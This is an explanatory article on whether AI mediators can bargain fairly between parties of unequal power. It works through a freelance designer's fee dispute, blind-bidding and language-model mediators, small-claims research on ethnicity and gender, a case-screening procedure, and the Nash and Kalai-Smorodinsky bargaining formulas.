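# Can AI mediators be trusted to bargain fairly between parties of unequal power?

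## What an AI mediator does and where bargaining power comes from

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. An AI mediator is a computer system that does some or all of the third party's work, such as questioning the parties, carrying offers between them, calming heated exchanges or proposing terms. Existing systems range from bidding formulas of the late 1990s to language models that take part in a chat. Most support a trained human mediator rather than replace one, according to *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School.

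People who bargain are rarely equals. One side may have more money, better information, more skill or more time, and a mediator that treats both sides alike can produce a settlement that reflects that inequality. Whether an AI mediator deserves trust in such a dispute depends partly on what kind of system it is and where the stronger side's advantage comes from.

### Mediator, arbitrator, agent, adviser

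The Singapore Convention, a treaty on enforcing mediated settlements across borders, defines mediation as any process in which parties try to settle with the help of a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Morris-Sharma (2025), in *The Singapore Convention on Mediation*, explains that this definition covers both facilitative mediation, where the mediator mainly helps people talk, and evaluative mediation, where the mediator also suggests solutions.

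An arbitrator decides the case. The American arbitration body AAA-ICDR (2025) offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator revises and authorises the outcome before the award is issued. Participation is voluntary, but a party that has opted in cannot reject an award it dislikes. In mediation, a party can refuse any proposal, though how much this freedom helps depends on what the party can expect without a settlement.

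A negotiating agent is an AI system that bargains for one party only. An adviser also serves one party, and might help it draft a reply or judge an offer, but doesn't deal with the opponent. Unlike an agent or adviser, a mediator has obligations to both sides.

An AI used in mediation can also be given the power to decide. The Program on Negotiation describes a lease dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 and a guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The human mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree to accept it if they couldn't settle. They resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000, $5,000 below ChatGPT's figure. If they had failed, they would have had to accept that figure, so they had in effect given ChatGPT an arbitrator's power.

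### One dispute in numbers

Suppose a client withholds $10,000 from a freelance designer who cannot afford a lawyer. The two disagree about whether the work met the brief. If talks fail, the designer expects to get $1,000, after accounting for the costs of pursuing the claim and the chance of losing it. The client expects to keep $4,000. Fees and delay would consume the other $5,000.

A party's fallback is what it expects to end up with if there is no agreement (bargaining theorists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point). The surplus is what an agreement yields beyond the sum of the fallbacks, here $5,000. The designer has no reason to accept less than $1,000. The client has no reason to pay more than $6,000, because a larger payment would leave it with less than its $4,000 fallback. The possible agreements are therefore payments from $1,000 to $6,000.

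A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Compared with no deal, a payment of either $1,200 or $5,800 is a Pareto improvement, so the test shows that the parties should settle but not at what price. Once they agree on a price, changing it helps one side only at the other's expense, but adding a term can still help both. Suppose they have agreed on $3,500, the client values the editable design files at $600, and preparing them would take $100 worth of the designer's time. Selling the files for $350 leaves each party $250 better off.

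A mediator can be very good at finding such extra gains and still oversee a lopsided division of the rest. Bargaining power, meaning whatever lets a party obtain a larger share, mainly affects the division. Even an equal split of the surplus gives the designer $3,500, about a third of the disputed fee, because the split starts from unequal fallbacks.

### Where the power comes from

The most direct source of bargaining power is a better fallback. If a free legal clinic takes the designer's case and lifts her fallback to $3,000, while the client's stays at $4,000, the range of deals both would accept narrows to between $3,000 and $6,000. An equal split now gives her $4,500, which is $1,000 more than before, even though she hasn't argued any better.

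Patience is different because it depends on what a party loses while talks continue, rather than on what happens if they fail. The designer's rent is due on Friday. If another week of talks costs her $200 in late charges, she is better off with $3,000 today than $3,150 next week. A client with cash in the bank can pressure her to accept less by replying slowly.

How much that client gains depends on what each side knows. If the client knows about the rent, it knows it can gain by waiting. If the designer doesn't know that the client would pay up to $6,000, an offer of $1,500 may look close to the client's limit. Negotiators guard their limits for this reason, and infolaw's *Smart settlement*, an article by the mediator Graham Ross, describes how this caution slows settlements and sometimes prevents them. A mediator that learns both fallbacks has the information each side would most like to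 have about the other.

Skill covers what a party does with its position, including when to concede, what to ask and how to package terms. Software can now supply this skill. In *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had received a semester of instruction and targeted coaching just before the task. Representation lets a party use someone else's skill, whether a lawyer's or a negotiating agent's. A lawyer can also change the party's fallback, because a threat to sue is more credible from someone able to carry it out.

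The last source of bargaining power is repeated use of the mediation service, which is easy to miss from inside a single dispute. The designer will probably use the service once. A client that often has disputes with freelancers may use it every month, learn which offers people accept, and become a customer the service is keen to keep. Frequent users can also get rules changed. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) gives an example from eBay, where Rule was the first full-time employee working on disputes. The site originally expelled any buyer who collected three strikes for unpaid items. High-volume buyers objected that a fixed number was unfair to people who bought so much, and eBay eventually replaced it with a limit on strikes within a period. Their complaint was reasonable, but a one-time buyer probably couldn't have won that change.

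### Three designs, one message

Suppose the designer writes, "I need the money by Friday, and I could take a bit less if you pay now." The mediator's design determines what happens to that sentence.

The oldest design uses a fixed rule to compute a settlement from numbers. In double-blind bidding, each side submits figures the other cannot see. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes how this worked at the American company Cybersettle. The insurer enters three offers, the claimant's lawyer enters three demands, and the system compares them round by round. If an offer exceeds the demand in the same round, the case settles at the midpoint. Suppose the client offers $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and the designer demands $7,000, $5,000 and $3,500. They fail to settle in the first two rounds, and they settle in the third at $3,750.

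This system would not pass on the designer's message. *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, on Google Patents, describes a preferred version that receives no information about the facts, the law or the injuries. This keeps the other side from exploiting her remark about the rent, but it also prevents the two sides from trading an early payment for a lower price, and her need for cash still pushes her demands down. The system can also settle a case when the offer comes close to the demand without meeting it, for instance when it reaches 70% of the demand.

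Splitting the difference has a known flaw, which Ross explains in the infolaw article. After the deal, the designer can work out the client's hidden bid, because the settlement is $250 above her demand and the bid must therefore have been $500 above it. The rule also rewards her for demanding more, as long as she doesn't exceed the bid. A final demand of $3,900 would have brought her $3,950, while a demand of $4,100 would have brought no deal. Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian system that Ross offers to other mediators, therefore uses an algorithm that favours whichever party makes more effort to settle. In 2019 it settled a small claim between two people without lawyers in under an hour, after more than three months of failed offers and a telephone mediation. This is one case, reported by someone with an interest in the product, but it shows that blind bidding can be used by people other than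 insurers.

A language model that joins the conversation can read the whole message. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, built such a mediator for a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. After each message, a small model rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the score was above seven, a larger model wrote a message to both parties. The instructions listed five reasons to intervene: escalation, deadlock, misunderstanding, a request for help, and "unreasonable demands". The last reason requires the model to judge fairness, but the instructions gave no standard for doing so.

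The researchers compared this mediator with novice crowd workers in the same role and with no mediator, across 164 disputes. The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the crowd workers, and the sellers' negative emotion fell after it spoke. Impasse rates were 47% with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but these differences were not statistically significant. The buyer was always another language model, so the results may not apply to disputes between two angry people. The study measured how much the parties gained but did not test whether a mediator protects the weaker one.

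In the designer's case, a model that tends to suggest trade-offs would probably use her sentence to propose a lower payment by Friday. Both sides might well prefer that to a later, larger sum. But the proposal would also draw the client's attention to her impatience, and the client could then ask for a bigger discount.

A hybrid system is meant to avoid this by having a language model identify the parties' preferences from what they say, and a solver produce the proposal. A solver is a program that searches for terms satisfying a stated rule. The conversations can be private. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), built for the preparatory stage before the parties meet, talks to all of them separately at the same time. A hybrid could ask the designer how much payment by Friday is worth to her and record $300. If the client says that paying early costs it $50, early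 payment adds $250 of surplus. A solver set to split that equally would lower the price by $175, from $3,500 to $3,325, and the client would not need to know about the rent.

The weak point is translating what the parties say into numbers. If the model takes the designer's worry as a sign that she expects nothing without a deal, it may record her fallback as $0 instead of $1,000. An equal split of the surplus then gives her $3,000 instead of $3,500, with no visible error in the arithmetic. Some preferences may also be hard to express as exact numbers. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* points out that traditional solutions assume a mediator can determine how much each party values every outcome. Its algorithm uses only the direction in which each party would most like the proposal to move.

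Older software left the translation to the parties. Smartsettle Infinity, which is related to Smartsettle ONE and designed for disputes with many issues, has the parties rate the importance of each issue, suggests packages, and, once they accept one, looks for gains it missed. Using it takes considerable training. It also lets a party disguise its own proposal as the system's suggestion so that the opponent won't reject it without considering it. That may help people settle, but it makes one side's proposal appear to come from a neutral mediator.

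### A short history of online dispute resolution

Until 1992 the body that managed the internet banned its commercial use, and few disputes arose online. Katsh, in *ODR*, dates the first significant online dispute resolution projects to 1996. In 1999 eBay asked his centre at the University of Massachusetts to mediate between buyers and sellers, and the pilot handled 200 disputes in two weeks. A start-up, SquareTrade, took over the work, and eBay brought it in-house in 2003. By 2010 the site was handling 60 million disputes a year, almost entirely with software. Many other start-ups that appeared around 1999 disappeared, but Cybersettle and Smartsettle were among those that survived. Rule found that purely voluntary agreement was not enough, because some sellers had a strong incentive to stonewall. eBay's process therefore began with diagnosing the problem, then moved to assisted negotiation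 and, if that failed, to a decision by eBay and its payment company, PayPal.

Public schemes without that power over both sides have struggled. The European Union's platform for consumer disputes drew two to three million visitors a year, but traders responded positively to only 2% of complaints, which left about 200 cases a year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which ordered the platform's closure from July 2025, gives these figures. Some American courts have also closed their online programmes. According to the Resolution Systems Institute, they cited low participation or trouble with the technology, including its inability to serve disabled people and people with limited English. A trader who expects to keep the money by ignoring a complaint has a good fallback, and even a skilled mediator cannot help if the trader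 does not take part.

### Trust in what, against whom, checked by whom

Whether an AI mediator is fair depends partly on the standard used. Procedural neutrality means treating the parties alike in the process, whatever their power, for example by giving them the same forms, deadlines and chance to speak. Outcome fairness means that the settlement meets a stated standard of justice. A mediator could treat the designer and the client identically and arrive at $3,500. If the contract plainly entitles her to the full fee, she has given up $6,500, largely because she could not afford to enforce the contract.

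The system must withstand parties that misreport, meaning they give it false preferences or a false fallback to gain a larger share. If the client falsely claims that it would keep $6,000 without a deal, and the mediator believes it, an equal split of the supposed surplus gives the designer $2,500 instead of $3,500. The system must also withstand its operator, which may have interests of its own. Rule had assumed that eBay could credibly mediate since it was neither buyer nor seller, but learned that users rarely saw it as impartial because it set their fees, promoted some listings over others and could suspend their accounts.

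Finally, someone has to be able to check how the mediator reached its result. Under a midpoint rule, either party can redo the sum, but the system on Google Patents permanently deletes the bids from failed rounds. This protects people who made a generous offer but leaves an auditor without a record of those bids. A conversational model leaves a transcript, but there is no formula to recalculate. Hale and Gratch ran theirs at a setting that keeps some randomness in the output, so the same conversation could produce a different intervention on a second run. In a hybrid, the designer could inspect the preferences that the model recorded for her, and an auditor with both parties' records could run the solver again. The designer could not rerun it herself without seeing the client's confidential answers.

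## Deciding whether a dispute should be mediated at all

A mediator should turn some cases away. Between 1974 and 1991, American legal scholars developed four arguments that informal, private settlement tends to harm the weaker party. They were writing about courts and human mediators, so each argument rests on assumptions that may not hold for software. *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) tested several of these claims in a small claims court in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The results give the critics some support, but leave open the harder question of what the weaker party would get if nobody mediated.

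### The case against private settlement

Galanter's *Afterword* restates the argument of a 1974 article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Galanter divides parties into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who have many similar cases over time. As LaFree and Rack summarise the argument, repeat players gain from expertise, economies of scale and relationships with the institution, and they can also influence the rules. The argument requires only that some parties appear more often than others and that practice helps. Both remain true when the mediator is a machine, and practice may help more with software. A company that meets the same model a hundred times can learn which phrasing produces the best proposals, which is harder to do with a hundred human mediators of different temperaments. An AI mediator can explain the process to a first-time user at almost no cost, but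 that only narrows the gap in expertise.

Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, compared civil settlement to plea bargaining because consent is often coerced in both. Settlement terms depend partly on what each side can spend. If they depended only on what a court would order, settlement might be harmless. A poorer party may lack the information to predict the result, need the money at once, or be unable to pay for a lawsuit. Her opponent can also estimate what a lawsuit would cost her and lower the offer accordingly.

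Suppose the designer has an even chance of winning the full $10,000, so her claim is worth $5,000 before costs. Pursuing it would cost her $4,000 in fees and delay, while defending it would cost the client $1,000. Their fallbacks are then the ones used earlier, $1,000 for her and $4,000 for the client, and an equal split of the surplus pays her $3,500. If a lawsuit cost each of them $2,500, the same split would pay her $5,000. She gets $1,500 less because the lawsuit would cost her more than it would cost the client.

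Fiss concedes that wealth distorts court judgments too, but points out that a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to take part. An AI mediator could do a little of this by telling the designer what a court would probably consider. That would help with her lack of information, but the mediator can't pay her rent or lower the court's fees. Fiss also argues that courts exist partly to interpret the law for everyone, and they lose the chance to do so when a case settles. Cheap automated mediation would add to that loss if it led more cases to settle.

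In *Fairness and Formality*, Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985) concluded from social science research that informal processes increase the risk of prejudiced behaviour, especially towards people with little power. They reasoned that situations can restrain or encourage prejudice, and that a courtroom's rules and expectation of fairness restrain it. LaFree and Rack describe a 1972 experiment that fits this view. Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave male law students a test case with a list of lawful and unlawful factors, and told them to consider only the lawful ones. Even students who admitted to a bias gave less weight to the unlawful factors.

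Mediation can be formal even outside a courtroom. Software can ask both sides the same questions, refer to the applicable law and keep a full record, so it could be more formal than a volunteer mediator. But the opponent's prejudice would still affect the offers, and a language model may have its own biases, which need separate testing.

Trina Grillo's 1991 article *The Mediation Alternative* is about divorcing couples whom courts had ordered to mediate. Grillo argued that mandatory mediation makes people speak in a setting they haven't chosen, often under an unwritten code that discourages anger and blame. A woman who has to talk only about the future may be unable to raise the facts that support her position. According to LaFree and Rack, Grillo and other feminist theorists also suspected that women might settle for less because they value relationships above money.

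The point about anger probably matters more for AI mediators, because language models are so good at softening messages. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, one of whom imagined a tool that would rewrite hostile messages. In the mediator's example, one parent swears at the other and says the other knew whose turn it was to collect the children. In the rewritten version, the first parent merely thought the other was collecting them. The rewrite removes the insult, but also the accusation that the other parent knowingly broke an arrangement. If the designer writes angrily that the client approved her work and then refused to pay, a mediator can calm the message but has to keep the word "approved".

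### What happened in Albuquerque

LaFree and Rack studied claims of up to $5,000 filed between September 1990 and August 1991. Claimants obtained an average of 65% of the amount they claimed when a judge decided the case and 61% when they settled in mediation. These results are similar, but the study did not randomly assign cases to court or mediation. Mediation cases were selected at random from claims that the respondent had answered, but parties could refuse, and claimants with lawyers refused more often. The court sample came from cases a judge had just decided, about a quarter of which had already been through mediation without agreement.

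The averages for different groups of claimants were further apart. "Anglo" here means non-Hispanic white, and most of the minority claimants were Hispanic.

| Claimants | Share of claim obtained in court | Share obtained in mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 74% | 71% |
| Anglo women | 60% | 69% |
| Minority women | 65% | 46% |
| Minority men | 55% | 40% |

Much of this reflected the kinds of cases people brought. Anglo men were more often repeat players, such as creditors collecting debts. When the researchers controlled for nine case features, the ethnic and gender differences in court were no longer statistically significant. In mediation, minority men still obtained about 20 cents less per dollar claimed than Anglo men. The gap for minority women was 15 cents and was not statistically significant, while Anglo women did about as well as Anglo men.

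Repeat players did well in both court and mediation, and mediation did not favour them more. Having a lawyer was associated with an extra 28 cents per dollar for the claimant in court, but only 4 cents in mediation, which was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that informality always helps the stronger side, although the lawyers who agreed to mediate may have been unusual.

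The ethnic gap depended on who mediated. Two volunteers, each with at least 40 hours of training, mediated most cases. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants obtained 72% of their claims on average and minority claimants 37%. With a mixed pair, the figures were 76% and 41%. With two minority mediators, they were 61% and 50%, and the difference was not significant. About half of the narrowing came from minority claimants getting more and half from Anglo claimants getting less. The samples are small, with fewer than 20 minority claimants in each group. Sharing a gender with the mediators did not protect people either. Six minority women whose cases went to two female mediators obtained only 6% of their claims on average.

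LaFree and Rack think respondents conceded less to minority claimants, and Anglo mediators more readily treated those claimants' demands for money as negotiable. In one vandalism case, the Anglo respondents had already confessed to most of the damage, but the two mediators described the Hispanic claimant as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the respondents clarify what they wanted. Minority claimants also settled more often for something other than money, such as a repair (26%, against 13% of Anglo claimants). The averages exclude these settlements, and a claimant who wanted a repair and got one hasn't necessarily lost. But one woman who said she was very satisfied with such a settlement also said she had not been comfortable confronting the other party.

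Replacing the volunteers with an unbiased machine would therefore deal with only part of the problem, because respondents could still refuse to concede and claimants could ask for less than they were owed.

Later research has not settled the matter. Bernard (2008), in *Minorities, Mediation and Method*, studied 125 small claims mediations involving minorities over four years and suggested that ethnicity, race or national origin may matter less than gender. This was a qualitative study of a single programme, so it cannot measure the size of either effect. In a review whose title ends with "We Still Don't Know", Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler examined whether alternative dispute resolution (mediation, arbitration and similar processes) encourages prejudice. Shack (2018) discusses their review in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*.

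### What the weaker party would get instead

The critics compare mediation with a hearing before a judge, but many disputes never reach a hearing. The Albuquerque court received about 9,000 civil cases in 1990, of which 40% were evictions. Of the rest, more than a third ended in a default or another judgment against the respondent without a hearing, and only a third reached a hearing or mediation. These figures are old, come from one court, and exclude people who never filed a claim. The designer might well be one of those people, since she could spend $4,000 trying to recover her money and still lose.

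People who do get a hearing don't meet their opponents as equals either. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, governments have generally done better in litigation than businesses and other organisations, which have done better than individuals.

A rule that kept all weaker parties out of mediation would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) makes this argument about victims of domestic violence, whom some programmes refuse to accept. One victim said that, ten years later, being cross-examined during her divorce was still the worst experience of her life. The article recommends screening for violence, attention to power imbalances and, where necessary, putting the parties in separate rooms.

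The reply is a good reason to offer mediation, but it does not justify whatever price results, since the client could use the same reply to defend an offer of $1,200. Mediation also has to reach the people who would otherwise lose by default. The Albuquerque study could not test whether it does, because it included only claims that respondents had answered.

### A screening procedure

Fiss doubted that anyone could sort cases in advance. The danger of settling depends on things like the parties' wealth, the supervision a case will need afterwards, and the need for a ruling on the law, and the subject of the lawsuit doesn't reveal these. A rule that sent car accidents to mediation and discrimination claims to court would send some cases of each kind to the wrong place. A mediator has an advantage over such a rule because it can question the parties at the start and again before they sign.

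Human mediators already interview parties about safety and readiness before mediation, according to Garcia Ayala and colleagues. All 21 of their interviewees said a case's suitability depends mainly on the parties' willingness to take part. Willingness is too weak a test between unequal parties, since someone may be willing only because every alternative is worse. The procedure below adds questions based on the critics' arguments. It is a starting point for designers of AI mediators, and nobody has validated it. The mediator should question each party separately and keep the answers private.

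| Concern | What to ask | Warning signs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion or violence | Has the other side hurt, threatened or punished you? Could taking part put you at risk? | Any report of abuse, fear of the other side's reaction, sudden agreement after outside contact | Stop the automated process and pass the case to a trained person. Decline if no such person is available or the danger continues. |
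| Inability to understand or refuse | What would you give up by agreeing? What happens if you say no? | The party can't explain the terms, thinks the mediator decides, or lets someone else answer | Add translation, time or an adviser. Pass the case to a person if the problem remains, and decline if the party still cannot make a free choice. |
| Need for a public precedent | Has this happened to other people? Do you want a ruling, or a change in the other side's conduct? | A disputed point of law, repeated complaints, a demand for secrecy | Explain what a private deal gives up and refer the party to a lawyer or regulator. Decline if the deal would hide continuing harm. |
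| Missing legal baseline | What do you think the law or the contract entitles you to, and why? | Neither side knows, or their answers are far apart | Supply neutral legal information before any offers. Pass unclear points to a lawyer. |
| No affordable exit | What will you do if talks fail, what will it cost, and when is the deadline? | "Nothing", an urgent need for cash, a deadline close at hand | Look for legal aid, a fee waiver or a cheaper court. Decline if the talks themselves would cost the party its right to sue. |

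Screening is most likely to fail in cases involving violence. StopVAW, a website on violence against women, warns that women who have been battered may not appear intimidated in mediation, even while they assess the risks of defying their partners. A calm typed answer is therefore poor evidence of safety, and a chat program cannot tell who is sitting next to the person typing. Garcia Ayala and colleagues also warn that an AI agent may misjudge such cases without recognising its own limits. The software can flag a possible danger, but a person should then decide whether to continue. If the mediation stops, the mediator should not tell the other party what prompted the decision.

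Many countries require mediation before litigation, which complicates the freedom to refuse. A party who has to attend must at least be able to leave without a penalty. Fiss raises the related problem that an organisation's representatives may accept terms that suit themselves rather than the organisation. The mediator should therefore find out who on each side has authority to approve a deal.

Precedent complicates the decision to mediate because a claimant may need settlement money while other people need a public ruling. *Against Secret Settlements*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, gives the example of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose secret settlements over many years showed how hard it is to monitor someone's behaviour after a private deal. Fiss did not want to force anyone to litigate, and a mediator shouldn't either. But a company whose software handles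 thousands of disputes could notice that the same respondent keeps appearing, which a single human mediator might never see. The company would need rules, known to users in advance, about what it may do with that knowledge.

A party who doesn't know what her claim is worth in court can't tell what she is giving up. The Albuquerque programme told its mediators to avoid giving opinions on likely court outcomes. LaFree and Rack suggest that a programme has to choose: mediators should tell the parties what a court would probably do if mediation is meant to replicate court results, or make clear how it differs if it is meant to be an alternative. Giving both sides the same legal information is a smaller step than correcting an unfair outcome, which requires a standard of fairness.

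### Screening the designer's dispute

Nobody has threatened the designer, and she can explain what she would lose by settling. If the dispute is only about whether one job met its brief, a public ruling would matter little to anyone else. If the client routinely refuses to make final payments to freelancers, a regulator or a joint claim might help her more than mediation. To understand her legal position, she needs the contract, the brief, any message approving the work, and an independent estimate of her chances.

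Her main problem is that she has no affordable alternative to mediation. Suppose a small claims court would hear the case without lawyers, cutting her costs from $4,000 to $500 and leaving the client's unchanged. Her fallback would rise from $1,000 to $4,500, and an equal split of the smaller surplus would give her $5,250 instead of $3,500. If she hadn't heard of that court, telling her about it before bargaining starts would raise her settlement by $1,750.

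She still has rent due on Friday. The mediator can ask the client how much of the $10,000 it disputes. If the client accepts that it owes $2,000, it can pay that now, without conditions, and the two can mediate over the other $8,000. The mediator should ask every respondent this question, so that asking it doesn't reveal her need for cash. A client that won't pay even what it admits it owes may be relying on delay to wear her down.

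The mediator should also record her deadline for suing and ask the client to agree in writing to extend it by the time spent in talks. If the client refuses and the deadline is close, the mediator should pause the talks and refer her to someone who can help her file the claim first.

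## Choosing a standard of fairness when power is unequal

An AI mediator that proposes a payment needs a rule for choosing it. Bargaining theorists have offered several formulas since 1950. Each measures the parties' gains from a baseline, usually their fallbacks if they reach no deal. In the designer's dispute, switching between the two best-known formulas changes the payment by a few hundred dollars, while changing the baseline can double it. Choosing the baseline is also a moral decision, because it determines whether the client may profit from being able to hold out longer than the designer.

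### Three formulas

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the baseline. If the client pays x dollars, the designer gains x − 1,000. The client keeps 10,000 − x instead of its $4,000 fallback, so it gains 6,000 − x. At a payment of $3,000, the designer gains $2,000 and the client $3,000, with a product of 6 million. At $3,500, each side gains $2,500 and the product reaches its maximum, 6.25 million.

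In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain while the other still gets its fallback. The designer could receive at most $6,000 and the client could keep at most $9,000, so each has a maximum gain of $5,000. Setting (x − 1,000)/5,000 equal to (6,000 − x)/5,000 again gives $3,500.

The equal-gain solution simply makes the two gains the same. Here that is the familiar equal split of the surplus, which also gives $3,500.

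All three formulas use utility, a number for how much a party values an outcome. They give the same answer here because each party's utility rises in proportion to money and the payment can be any amount both would accept. Their axioms, the conditions their inventors thought any reasonable solution should meet, show how the formulas differ.

Nash required that no other deal could make one party better off without making another worse off (Pareto efficiency), that parties in identical positions get identical results (symmetry), and that the units used to measure utility not affect the outcome (scale invariance). He also required that removing deals nobody was going to choose not change the outcome (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies all four axioms.

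Suppose the client's accounting rules cap any settlement at $4,000. The Nash payment stays at $3,500, because the cap rules out only higher payments. The Kalai-Smorodinsky payment falls to $2,875, because it gives each party the same fraction of their maximum gain, and the designer's maximum is now $3,000 while the client's is still $5,000. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, a client could therefore save $625 by inventing a cap.

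Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth axiom with individual monotonicity. This requires that if new options let a party gain at least as much as before at every level of the other's gain, that party should not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this requirement. Suppose a client and a designer must choose among packages of future work. They can't add cash payments, but they can draw lots between packages. One package gives each of them a gain of $3,000, a second gives the client $4,000 and the designer nothing, and a third does the reverse. The Nash solution is the first package. Now add a package worth $4,000 to the client and $2,800 to the designer. The designer could now gain at least as much as before at every level of the client's gain, yet the Nash solution moves to the new package and leaves her with $200 less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution becomes a lottery with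 an expected gain of about $3,077 for each.

The equal-gain solution, one of a family called proportional solutions, is monotonic but not scale invariant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) compares such properties and concludes that no single solution is clearly best. A designer of AI mediators therefore has to decide which failure would do the most harm. In a small money dispute, a rule that rewards invented caps seems worse than one that occasionally mishandles packages of future work.

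### What happens when the fallbacks change

If utility is proportional to money and there is no cap, all three formulas give the same sum, $5,000 plus half the difference between the designer's fallback and the client's.

| Situation | Designer's fallback | Client's fallback | Surplus | Payment to designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dispute | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 + $2,500 = $3,500 |
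| Funded lawyer | $6,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 + $1,000 = $7,000 |
| Threat of delay | $0 | $3,800 | $6,200 | $0 + $3,100 = $3,100 |

In the second case, a charity pays for the designer's lawyer. Suing now costs her nothing, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, and the client's costs double to $2,000. The client's payment to her also doubles, although the work and the contract are the same.

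In the third case, the client threatens to drag out any lawsuit. Delay would cost the client $200 and wipe out the designer's $1,000 fallback. The threat lowers her payment by $400 even if the client never carries it out. In general, a threat helps the side making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more, and the threatening side gains 50 cents for each dollar of the difference.

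A threat works only if the other side believes it. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) argues that a bargaining model must explain why a party would carry out its threat after talks fail. A client that cared only about this dispute would have no reason to spend $200 on delay, but one that deals with many freelancers might spend it to earn a reputation for being difficult. A mediator should find out which kind of client it faces before entering $0 and $3,800 as the fallbacks.

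Binmore, an economist, has a deeper objection to the baseline in the usual calculation. Economists often use what the parties would get if they abandoned the talks for good, which Binmore calls the exit point. The fallbacks in the table are exit points. He argues that the baseline should usually be the impasse point, which is what the parties get while they are still talking without a deal, as during a strike.

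His argument relies on a model by Ariel Rubinstein in which two people take turns making offers. Suppose the $10,000 sits in escrow, where neither side can use it, and each round of delay makes the money worth 10% less to both sides. The first to propose can ask for $5,263 and leave the other $4,737. The other side accepts because refusing would bring it at most $5,263 a round later, which is worth $4,737 now. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches $5,000 each, which is the Nash solution with a baseline of zero.

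The fallbacks of $1,000 and $4,000 don't affect this result, because each party does better than its fallback. A fallback matters only when it exceeds what the party would otherwise receive. With the funded lawyer, the designer would get $6,000 rather than $7,000.

Patience does affect the result. If the designer discounts the future at twice the client's rate, she gets a third of the money in escrow instead of half. If the client holds the $10,000 during the talks and loses nothing by waiting, it only needs to offer her about $1,000, just enough to stop her from suing. The model assumes that both sides are perfectly rational and know each other's preferences, so these figures are not forecasts. But they are a good reason for a mediator to ask that the disputed money go into escrow before bargaining starts.

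### Why greater need lowers the share

So far we have assumed that a dollar is worth the same to both sides. Suppose instead that the designer's utility from a gain is the square root of its amount in dollars. Her first $100 is then worth 10 units of utility, while an increase from $2,400 to $2,500 is worth only about one. This could plausibly describe someone with rent due on Friday. It also describes someone who dislikes risk, since she would accept a certain gain of $1,250 in place of an even chance of $5,000 or nothing.

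If her gain is g dollars and the fallbacks are the original ones, the Nash solution maximises √g × (5,000 − g). This is largest when 5,000 − g equals 2g, so g is about $1,667 and the client pays her about $2,667. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum utility. Her fraction is √(g/5,000) and the client's is 1 − g/5,000. These are equal when g is about $1,910, so the client pays her about $2,910 and each side gets roughly 62% of its maximum utility.

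Both formulas have cut her payment because she needs the money more. If $100 moves from her to the client, starting from the equal split, her utility falls by about 2%, because she keeps the first dollars, which matter most to her. The client's gain rises by 4%, so the product of her utility and the client's gain goes up. The Nash formula keeps moving money to the client until the two percentages match. The client pays less because she is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

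Many people would call this the opposite of fairness, and Binmore would not defend it as fair, because he holds that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical concept. It is meant to predict what self-interested bargainers would agree on under ideal conditions, so it should be judged only on its accuracy. A mediator that presented $2,667 as a fair payment because it came from the Nash formula would be treating a prediction as a recommendation.

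The obvious remedy is to give both parties equal gains in utility, but this requires comparing one person's utility with another's. If one unit of the designer's utility counts the same as $1 of the client's gain, equalising their gains gives her about $5,930. If it counts the same as $100, she gets about $2,340. Both calculations use the same preferences, and neither party's choices show which exchange rate is right. Choosing a rate requires a moral judgement about how much her rent matters compared with the client's cash.

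An AI mediator could avoid penalising need by calculating in dollars, which returns the payment to $3,500. That is also a judgement, since it treats a dollar as equally important to both sides. But it is easy to explain, and the designer doesn't lose money by admitting that she needs it.

### Threat advantage

Philosophers debated whether a fair settlement should reflect bargaining power long before anyone considered automating mediation. *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955) describes two musicians in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, and Matthew's is neither playing.

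Matthew can therefore tolerate the noise that would follow a failure to agree. Because he has less to lose from disagreement, which game theorists call a threat advantage, he can hold out for more evenings. On the payoffs listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Nash solution gives him 93% of the evenings and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him 64%. If the baseline were silence instead of noise, the figures would be 69% and 56%. In this example, changing the formula affects his share about as much as changing the baseline.

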